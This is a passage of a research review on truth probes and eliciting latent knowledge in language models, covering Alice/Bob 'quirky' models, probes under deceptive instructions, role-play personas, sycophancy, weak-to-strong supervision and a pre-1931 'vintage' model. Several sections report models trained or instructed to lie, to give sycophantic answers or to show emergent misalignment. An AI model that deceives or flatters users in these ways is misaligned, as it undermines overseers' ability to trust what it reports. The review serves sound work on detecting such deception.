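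relative confidence = ½Var(maths) / [½Var(maths) + ½Var(politics) + ¼(difference in averages)²].

This measure is 1 if every political claim gets the same score, midway between the scores for correct and incorrect maths. It is 0.5 if the political scores are spread out exactly like the maths scores. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a value of 0.6 means the political scores are still about 82% as spread out.

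Some unsupervised methods failed by learning to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping failed differently, labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. The political claims were chosen because they have no objective answer, so these labels cannot have followed the truth and instead reflected a coherent point of view.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve results in two ways. One was to combine many probes, since at least one might have found truth. In the simplest version, each probe votes, and the method reverses any probe that disagrees with the rest more often than it agrees. Ensembles built from PCA directions avoided the political-leaning feature on LIAR. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the probes share, and the ensembles did not help on a set of news-site comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content but most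 methods tracked toxicity instead.

The other approach was to add labels from easy questions. Canavan and colleagues either trained a probe on labeled and unlabeled data together, or gave each probe in an ensemble a weight based on its AUROC on number comparisons. Their formula gives a probe that scores 0.9 on the comparisons about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. Adding the labels sometimes helped, but not reliably. They can filter out probes that track punctuation or political leaning, because neither is related to which of two numbers is larger. But people get those comparisons right, so a probe that tracks human belief would get as much weight as one that tracks truth.

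## Do probes follow the truth when a speaker, a user or a role says otherwise?

Questions on which everyone is wrong are hard to collect, so researchers create a single speaker who is wrong, which is easier. The speaker can be a character that the model imitates, a role that it plays, or a user who states an opinion. Researchers then check whether a truth probe's output matches what the speaker says, as it did for some unsupervised probes with the film expert whose opinion the prompt repeated. If it matches, the probe is reading what the current text treats as true; otherwise it is reading something more stable, which could be the model's own belief or what people generally believe.

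### A model that makes mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given "Bob" should call a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 14 = 47. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve tasks, for a total of 96 models.

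They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only. On those prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues measured how far each probe got from a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers, to a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

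The best method, a probe fitted to labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling AUROC. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores).

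These results come from middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead, which makes sense if the model computes the correct answer first and then what to say. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at any other layer. This rule doesn't use Bob's prompts, so a researcher could follow it without knowing where the model gives wrong answers.

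Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This drop is surprising because unsupervised methods are meant to be useful for training on questions that nobody can label.

The experiment is strong evidence that a probe can read more than the answer a model is about to give, but weaker evidence about human belief. Bob's mistakes came from light fine-tuning after pretraining. Human misconceptions appear throughout the pretraining text, so a model may store them quite differently.

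### When truth and the expected answer have the same labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines what happens when a probe learns the expected answer. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to read either one.

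With rivals, the truth label is always the reverse of the expected-answer label, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the expected answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rivals. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals, with true labels, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth and the first probe had learned something else.

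This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it was trained on labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also states the bit explicitly, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. The result shows that a very low score doesn't prove that a model no longer represents the truth, but it is weak evidence of what the model believes.

Refitting a probe for every new prompt can also make a change in the probe look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. For one of them, a freshly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe fitted once on a reference prompt and then frozen scored 0.986. Both were perfect on allies. The model and the test conversations were the same for both probes, so the difference on rivals came from the probes.

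The same ambiguity affects experiments with ordinary facts. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models either to judge statements correctly or to be deceptive and judge them incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% with the truthful instruction to 10% with the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict its "True" or "False" answer under both instructions.

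Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual signal and swaps the answer later. That may be right, but they trained separate probes for each instruction. When a model nearly always gives the opposite of the truth, a probe can predict its answer either by detecting the truth and reversing it or by detecting the planned answer directly.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the features under deceptive and truthful instructions differed most around layers 10–16, while those under neutral and truthful instructions stayed close. So the instruction changes the model's processing well before it answers. The change could be in how the model represents the statement's truth, or it could only reflect the instruction to lie.

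### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

Role-play is a more natural test, because a model can play a character who is wrong about many things at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses 15 historical personas, ten real people and five typical figures of an era. Each persona has two sets of statements that are false today. The persona would have accepted the "era-believed" statements, such as Darwin's "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rejected the "era-false" ones, which cover the same topics. A probe that tracks truth should score both sets low, while one that tracks the persona's opinion should score only the era-believed set high.

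They trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The "lift" is how much an intervention raises the scores of a set of falsehoods on this scale.

Two of the interventions trained the model to play a persona. Persona fine-tuning trained it on 300 answers written in character. Character training taught it to prefer answers that fit a written description of the persona's voice and worldview, and then to describe itself in character.

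For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated topics. They tested whether each model would stand by a false claim when someone replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and rely on the claim in later reasoning. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

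| Intervention | Lift | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the first two concern what the personas believed, while the 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. Emergent misalignment produced almost no lift on neutral topics.

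Persona fine-tuning raised the probe's reading of Darwin's mistakes only slightly, even though the models adopted the persona. They gave the persona's identity in 98% of their answers to questions such as where they were born. When challenged, they usually abandoned Darwin's mistakes. This suggests that the direction tracks something more stable than the current speaker's opinion.

Character training moved the probe further and also affected facts that are true today, which the trained models denied 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The truth direction also turned, and the cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.40 (1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle). Some training therefore seems to change what a model represents as true as well as what it says.

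### Why the persona's own mistakes score higher

Even with shallow role-play, the probe treated the persona's mistakes differently from other falsehoods. As an invented example, suppose both kinds of falsehood start with a raw score of −2. Under the Darwin prompt, falsehoods Darwin would have rejected fall to −4, but those he believed fall only to −3. Sturgeon and colleagues found a gap in this direction for all 15 personas, with both prompting and persona fine-tuning.

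The probe might be partly reading what the persona believes. Sturgeon and colleagues argue against this. They trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

They also warn that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. That could explain the gap, because a sentence about the aether is more likely in a conversation with Darwin than a falsehood he would have rejected. The aether's general plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because the gap compares changes in score, so any plausibility the statement had from the start cancels out.

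The gap here also depends on the choice of probe. It appeared with a probe fitted to the original model, but almost disappeared when Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each persona-fine-tuned model. Given Jayabahu's findings, it would be rash to treat either result as the correct one.

One result does connect the probe to the model's behaviour. When a statement scored one standard deviation above the mean, the model defended it about 27% of the time, compared with 7% when a statement scored one standard deviation below. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

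### Conversations that reverse the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much less reassuring result with Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a probe to the model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, then subtracted the probe's score for the incorrect answer from its score for the correct one. This margin is negative when the probe scores the incorrect answer higher.

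They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for basic science questions. The probe might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples with correct labels to its training data. The new probe had to rely on something that stayed the same when the expected answer changed.

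That probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about chakras but had hardly changed for general science questions. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell from 78% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's reading shifted back and forth as the model switched sides. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun was full of falsehoods but had very little effect on the reading. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. If so, the probe was tracking what was true according to the role, at least on the topics the model had discussed in that role.

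The consciousness example is less clear than the chakra one. Its questions include whether the model has subjective experiences, and the answer labeled "factual" is that it doesn't. Nobody can check that label the way they can check whether sound travels through a vacuum.

These conversations reversed the probe, while Sturgeon and colleagues' personas barely moved it, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The persona prompts gave a character's identity, era and style, whereas the conversations contained statements attributed to the model on the same topics that Lampinen and colleagues tested. Lampinen and colleagues also read the activations at the model's answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement from the user. This second difference probably doesn't explain much, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statement in the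 model's own turn.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on false answers that models had produced in character. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half given as a plain assistant and half as personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Only the false answers came with a persona prompt, so a probe could have separated the two halves by detecting the prompt. To rule this out, they also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed.

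To find out why, they built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely than a right one. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the last, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. Every earlier probe failed at least one test.

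A new linear probe passed all three. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with instructions, so it couldn't succeed by tracking obedience. The earlier probes' failures therefore show that ordinary training data often leads to a direction that doesn't track the facts during role-play, not that these models lack one that does.

### Giving in to a mistaken user

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why truth probes generalize well in some studies and badly in others. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

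The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again after a user had claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model had switched to the one the user preferred.

The probes got a similar score on a set that Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and the researchers label the true ones as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would therefore get every pair the wrong way round and score 0. A score near 0.5 means that the probes did not consistently follow either the facts or the user's expectation. Probes trained on the inverted labels scored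 about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which would be expected if they had partly learned to classify true statements as false and false ones as true.

A probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that training on one domain finds a mixture of them. The joint probe must detect more than literal truth, because it has to classify a true statement as honest in one domain and as a lie in another. When the researchers steered a smaller Llama model along a general direction, it became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while steering along most of the specialised directions made it slightly better.

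Their analysis also weakens one of Sturgeon and colleagues' arguments, because it suggests that a cosine near zero between the truth direction and the persona's opinions is not enough to show that the two are unrelated. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so two probes can be perpendicular and still give related scores. The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, while a version weighted by how much the activations vary explained 98%.

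Post-training made sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on the ordinary statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in base models, but only 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.59 in the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations.

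But the chat model may not be lying. A user with a doctorate in mathematics who names an answer gives some evidence for it, and a model that accepts this evidence and switches to the user's answer may no longer take that answer to be false. A probe that accurately read the model's belief would then not flag the answer as a lie.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give behavioural evidence for this reading. They took questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly, then added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models gave in more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and the source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.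 Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer also made little difference, so a wish to please the user can't explain much of the effect.

Models that resisted the user more also tended to resist good evidence more. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed a credible source less often (27% against 98%). These experiments measured the models' answers, so they don't show what a truth probe would have detected.

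*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual questions, describes a probe fitted on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then frozen. After the user spoke again, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model settled on. The model may have changed its belief, or the probe may have been reading the model's current answer all along.

### When context should change the reading

A probe that reads belief should respond to relevant information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing premises before a statement. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should make "The children are wet" more probable. They also used school science questions. Without premises, one of their probes on Llama2-7b gave the proposed answers an average probability of 0.50. With premises, the averages were as follows.

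| What comes before the proposed answer | Answer that the premises support | Answer that the premises contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Premises called correct | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Premises called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The probe's score moved in the right direction, but irrelevant text also affected it. For probes trained without premises, unrelated sentences or random characters often moved the score about as far as a relevant premise did. A change in the score therefore does not always mean that the model's belief has changed.

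Schouten and colleagues also compared a base model, OLMo-7B, with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model's later layers were more sensitive to whether the text labeled a premise correct or incorrect. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. If so, this could help explain why Ying and colleagues found sycophancy harder to detect in chat models.

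Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between a statement's truth directions with and without an accompanying passage, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. We would expect this from a model that weighs new evidence, but also from one that accepts whatever it reads.

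### One speaker's belief and everyone's

The better probes in these experiments still track the facts when Bob, Darwin or a flat-earther is wrong. They are therefore not tracking that speaker's opinion, but they could be tracking what well-informed people believe today. Most people now think the Earth goes round the Sun, even when the model is playing a Ptolemaic astronomer, so a feature for present-day opinion would stay as steady as a feature for truth.

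The labels cannot separate the model's usual belief from the human consensus, because they come from present-day knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues count the existence of the aether as false because modern physicists reject it. Ying and colleagues base their ethical statements on what people generally recognize as ethical. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the plain assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, so in their data the model's usual belief always matches the consensus.

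This was partly a practical choice. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't use questions that human experts find difficult, because they would have had no correct answers to check the probes against.

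## Do these representations reach beyond what humans know?

Researchers have so far taken their labels from what people know today, but eliciting latent knowledge matters most for questions where people have no answer or the wrong one. Burns argued in 2022 that a language model that knows more than any human would also represent whether answers to those questions are true.

Burns considered a list of questions that a model can answer and no human can, each followed by its correct answer. Burns predicted that a model reading this list would answer new questions of the same difficulty correctly, because a good predictor of text would predict that a run of correct answers will continue. To do this, the model would have to recognise that the earlier answers are correct and infer that the writer gives correct answers, just as it might infer from an angry opening that a reviewer is unhappy. Burns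 concluded that the model would represent the truth of such answers internally.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model could learn about a writer by checking the writer's answers against its own knowledge. People wrote nearly all of the training text, so the model might start with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the writer is an ordinary person guessing rather than a source that always knows. A guesser gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so each correct answer halves those odds. After 14 correct answers, the all-knowing source is more likely by 1.6 to 1, and after 20, by about 105 to 1. Without checking the answers, the model would have only 20 arbitrary yeses and noes, which are no evidence of which kind of writer produced them.

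But models can also infer a writer's reliability from style. If the list looks like an exam answer key, the model might answer as accurately as it can without checking the earlier answers. It would then continue the list correctly, as Burns predicted, without representing whether those answers are true.

Christiano agreed that the model would continue Burns's list correctly and that, on a suitable reading of "represent", it would represent truth. He doubted only that it would represent truth in a simple way. Training text contains many sentences that assert or deny ordinary facts, so one shared feature for truth could be useful across many topics. But nobody can write Burns's list, because it needs answers that no human has, so nothing like it appears in ordinary training text. The model would have to extend what it learned from ordinary facts.

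### Knowledge without sentences

Burns also worried that a model could have superhuman beliefs that it never connects to language, because the truth of a sentence might not be useful enough for the model to compute every time. His example was MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose concepts go beyond human ones but have no link to words. Christiano was more concerned about this than about the other problems Burns listed. He wanted to know whether methods for finding truth would work on Go-playing systems and others that aren't trained on language.

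Researchers have since studied AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although its training included no human games and did nothing to encourage human-like play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar results for the board game Hex, and uses behavioural tests to link the concepts to how the system plays. But a search that starts from human concepts can only find concepts that people already have.

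In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans may not know. Like researchers who look for a truth direction, they assumed that a concept is a direction in the activations. For each concept, they used both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible continuations to find the vector with the smallest total weight that satisfied a set of constraints. They kept the vector only if it could teach another AI something useful and contained information found in the activations for AlphaZero's games but not in those for human games.

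They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would continue with a rook capture on the kingside, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the queenside. After studying such examples, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

This is good evidence that a direction in a network's activations can carry knowledge that people lack, even though the study had only four participants and measured improvement by agreement with AlphaZero. It also illustrates Burns's worry. Schut and colleagues note that communicating such knowledge may require new language. They avoided this problem by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples, so nobody had to translate the concepts into statements that could be true or false.

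AlphaZero has an output that estimates who will win, and we can read it without a probe. It is harder to get answers to questions the system was not built to answer, such as why a plan works. A language model has an advantage here because it uses the same network to solve problems and to write about them. The chess results don't show whether it would connect its problem-solving to its writing.

### Answers that a program can check

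Burns and Christiano were mostly discussing models that learn by predicting human text. Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts, and a program runs code against tests, compares the final number with a known result or checks each line of a formal proof. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans lists algorithms alongside human judges as a source of reliable training examples. He points to game-playing systems, where a computer can work out who won.

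The two kinds of training can pull in opposite directions. Take a problem that 90% of human authors get wrong in the same way.

| How the model answers | Loss when predicting the authors' answers | Attempts that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| As the authors do: 10% right, 90% wrong | 0.47 bits | 10% |
| Almost always correctly: 99% right, 1% wrong | 5.98 bits | 99% |

The checker rewards a model that is almost always right, even though text prediction heavily penalises it. The argument that models learn only what people believe assumes that truth reaches the training text only through human belief. A checker gives models another way to learn what is true, because a program passes or fails its tests whatever anyone believes.

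Models' answers now go beyond what people had worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. A model that could only repeat human opinion would not have found those solutions.

Chandra and colleagues tested AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tools and web access, gave the correct final answer to 49. Several more of its answers had seemed wrong until the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

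Before that correction, anyone training a reporter on the experts' solutions would have labelled Astra's correct answers "false" and so penalised an honest reporter. A human simulator might have gained little from those labels, though, because a slip in a long calculation is hard to predict.

These problems are only slightly beyond what people know. Solving them means applying known techniques to new cases, and the experts could recognise their errors once they looked. Chandra and colleagues also ran each system only once per condition. Some experts had used AI while preparing their solutions, so the answers may have leaked.

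### Why a correct answer doesn't reveal a truth direction

Astra's score shows that it can find correct answers, but a truth probe reads a model's activations while it processes a statement. One of the physics problems is to find the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a particular four-dimensional model. The expected solution is to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them numerically and analyse the output, so much of the computation takes place outside the network.

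Now suppose a researcher gives the model only the sentence "The Page time is 1.7" (an invented value) and applies a probe at the full stop. The model has had one pass through its layers for each token and no chance to run a program. It may not have worked out whether the sentence is true, and if it hasn't, no probe can find the answer. Truth directions become unreliable even when a model has to compute and keep only a few intermediate results, as with the statement about which listed cities are in Germany.

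If the researcher included the model's full working before the sentence, a high score would be ambiguous, because the probe might only detect that the sentence gives the answer the model reached.

The model could also hold the knowledge in a form that a general truth probe misses. A model that writes proofs does better if it detects a false step before building on it, so training with a checker may well produce some internal signal for errors. But that signal need not lie along the direction that separates true statements like "Paris is in France" from false ones like "Baghdad is in China", because the model would get the same reward with a narrower signal, such as one meaning "this program will fail its tests".

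A more direct test would use the problems that experts first got wrong. Researchers would fit a probe to ordinary facts, show the model the expert's original answer and the corrected one without the steps behind either, and see which the probe scores higher. Chandra and colleagues compared only final answers, and outside researchers cannot read Astra's activations. Outside researchers could try an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 50 problems with web access, provided it solved any that the experts first got wrong.

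Even a successful result would leave open whether the method works on questions whose answers people have no other way to check. Eliciting latent knowledge is about those questions, such as whether a plan has a hidden flaw that no test looks for. Training on answers that a program can check therefore brings back the problem of easy-to-hard generalization, although the easy questions now include some that people cannot answer unaided.

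### Supervisors who know less than the model

Researchers can already study how a model generalises from a less capable teacher by using a small model as the teacher. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model labels the training data and a stronger model learns from those labels. According to OpenAI, the strong model might learn to imitate the weak model's errors, or the training might draw out abilities the strong model already has.

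The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with perfect labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 80% of the time, and the same student would reach 90% if trained on perfect labels, then the student has recovered half the gap between 70% and 90%. EleutherAI, a research group, explains that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, recovers none of the gap.

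Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. When they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Plain fine-tuning left the strong models far short of their full capabilities.

The student therefore learned something better than its supervisor's labels. But training on those labels rewards imitation. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right matches only 70% of the labels, while one that copies the supervisor perfectly matches all of them. According to EleutherAI's account of the experiments, in some cases the student eventually learned the supervisor's mistakes too, and its real accuracy began to fall before training ended. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong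 Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It recommends a supervisor that generalises well and has well-calibrated confidence, and warns against training the student for too long.

Human supervisors may be easier to imitate than GPT-2, because a language model may already represent what people would say but has had much less reason to learn what a small model would get wrong. The experiments could therefore underestimate how likely imitation is with human labels. These experiments also used tasks with known answers, as did the probing experiments with "Alice" and "Bob", even for their harder questions.

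Wen and colleagues came closer to the real problem by using a task that people do badly, guessing a blogger's gender. Their annotators labeled 48 training pairs with only 53.8% accuracy, and giving a model those labels as examples drew out less of its ability than the unsupervised method did. But the study tested the model's answers rather than a truth direction, and the bloggers themselves knew the correct answers.

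Canavan and colleagues tested linear probes and other methods on sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when the two kinds were equally common, partly because other features, such as length, were prominent. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in the cases that matter. If a method is meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss, nobody has the labels that would reveal its mistakes.

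### A model that stops in 1930

Researchers can also train a model on old text and test it on what people have discovered since. Evans calls such a model a vintage language model. He suggested them mainly for testing forecasting and scientific invention, but they would also suit the dispute over truth directions, because they can be tested on questions that researchers can now answer but that nobody who wrote the training text could.

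*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930-13b, the largest such model that its developers know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes an exchange in which someone asked whether a second world war was coming. The model's answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

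Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. It is available for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The experiment would sort statements by whether they are true and whether people believed them in 1930. For example, biologists generally accepted from the 1920s until 1956 that human body cells have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46.

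| Statement | True? | Believed in 1930? | Score if the probe tracks a better-informed model's belief | Score if the probe tracks human belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth goes round the Sun | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| The Sun goes round the Earth | No | No | Low | Low |
| Human body cells normally have 46 chromosomes | Yes | No | High | Low |
| Human body cells normally have 48 chromosomes | No | Yes | Low | High |

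Researchers would fit the probe only to statements like those in the top two rows, where truth and the beliefs of 1930 agree. They would then test it on a hundred pairs like the chromosome statements and count how often the true version gets the higher score. The count should be near 0 if the probe tracks human belief, and near 100 if it tracks the model's own belief and the model knows which version is true.

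The true statements must also be ones that a good enough reader of pre-1931 text could have worked out. Theophilus Painter, whose 1923 study helped to establish the figure of 48 human chromosomes, had earlier reported finding only 46 in his clearest specimens, so there was some evidence in print. William Shanks's calculation of π to 707 decimal places, published in 1873, is an even clearer example, because anyone able to do the arithmetic could have found the mistake. It goes wrong at the 528th place, and nobody noticed until the 1940s.

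Combining separate bodies of writing is another promising source. Evans points out that a vintage model could be trained on both Western and Chinese texts that no scholar of the time had read together. The model might be able to draw a conclusion that follows from two such texts but that no person had drawn.

Sturgeon and colleagues' study of historical personas is the closest existing design. Their dataset includes falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted and statements that are true today but that people of his era would have rejected. However, they tested modern models, which were trained on text that reflects present-day beliefs. The training data for talkie should not include such text.

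### Leaks, ignorance and old books

Some later text got through Levine and colleagues' filters, so the current Talkie model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A smaller version could name the US president in 1936 and describe his legislation. Later text can get in because editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the training text of their own vintage model, but still concluded that eliminating every leak is difficult.

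Suppose the probe tracks the beliefs of 1930, but later text has leaked into the training data and taught the model the modern answer in 20 of the 100 pairs. The true version would then score higher in 20 pairs, the same result as if the model had worked out those answers for itself.

Researchers could estimate the leak with facts that nobody could have inferred in 1930, such as the winners of later elections. Without a leak, the probe should prefer the true version in about 50 of 100 such pairs. If it prefers the true version in 60, about 20 of the answers probably leaked, and the probe was right by chance on half of the other 80. A leak of that size could explain the 20 correct chromosome-style pairs, if scientific facts leak as often as election results.

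Ignorance is a harder problem. If talkie has no better evidence than the biologists of 1930, it will also believe that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The probe would then match popular opinion whether it tracks the model's own belief or what humans believe. A score near 0 would therefore do little on its own to distinguish the two, but a score near 100 that leaks cannot explain would be strong evidence that the direction can go beyond human belief.

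Burns's list of hard questions could help here, because researchers can write it for a model whose knowledge stops at 1930. They would give talkie questions with correct answers that contradict the beliefs of its time, then test whether it answers new questions correctly. The list should also include popular beliefs that were correct, or the model could succeed by always contradicting popular belief.

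If talkie continued the list correctly while the probe still followed the beliefs of 1930, the model would have usable knowledge that the direction did not represent. This would be a serious problem for the claim that a truth direction reveals what a model knows. Researchers would have to run the probe both with and without the list, because Burns allowed that a model might need a suitable prompt before it represented such truths. If talkie could not continue the list, the low probe score would probably reflect ignorance.

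The modern twin would serve as a control for the materials. Its training text includes the modern answers, so both views predict that its probe will score them higher. If the probe fails on the twin, the statements may be badly worded or the model may be too small to store the facts. We cannot use the twin to decide between the two views, because truth and human belief agree in its training text.

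Researchers would also have to define "believed in 1930" carefully, because Talkie learned from older books too, and these may contain ideas that scientists had abandoned by then. Its typical source might therefore differ from what experts believed in 1930. Researchers could address this by keeping only statements that both the older texts and the experts of 1930 got wrong.

The base model suits this test better than the chat version. To train the chat version, Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and converse with it, which could have introduced modern ideas. Chat training may also have made talkie's knowledge harder to measure. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions drawn from texts of 1831–1930, scoring them by the probability they gave to each possible answer. On questions of knowledge and inference, the base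 version of talkie was right 44.0% of the time, the modern twin 34.1%, and talkie's chat version 25.1%.

A model's surprise at a statement would be a poor substitute for a truth probe. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity, which is higher when text is less expected. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, even though the model's writing did not express more doubt about unfamiliar questions. But the real events were part of the history its training text covered. For a vintage model, true events from after the cutoff are unexpected too. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, and those from after 1930 were more surprising to it.

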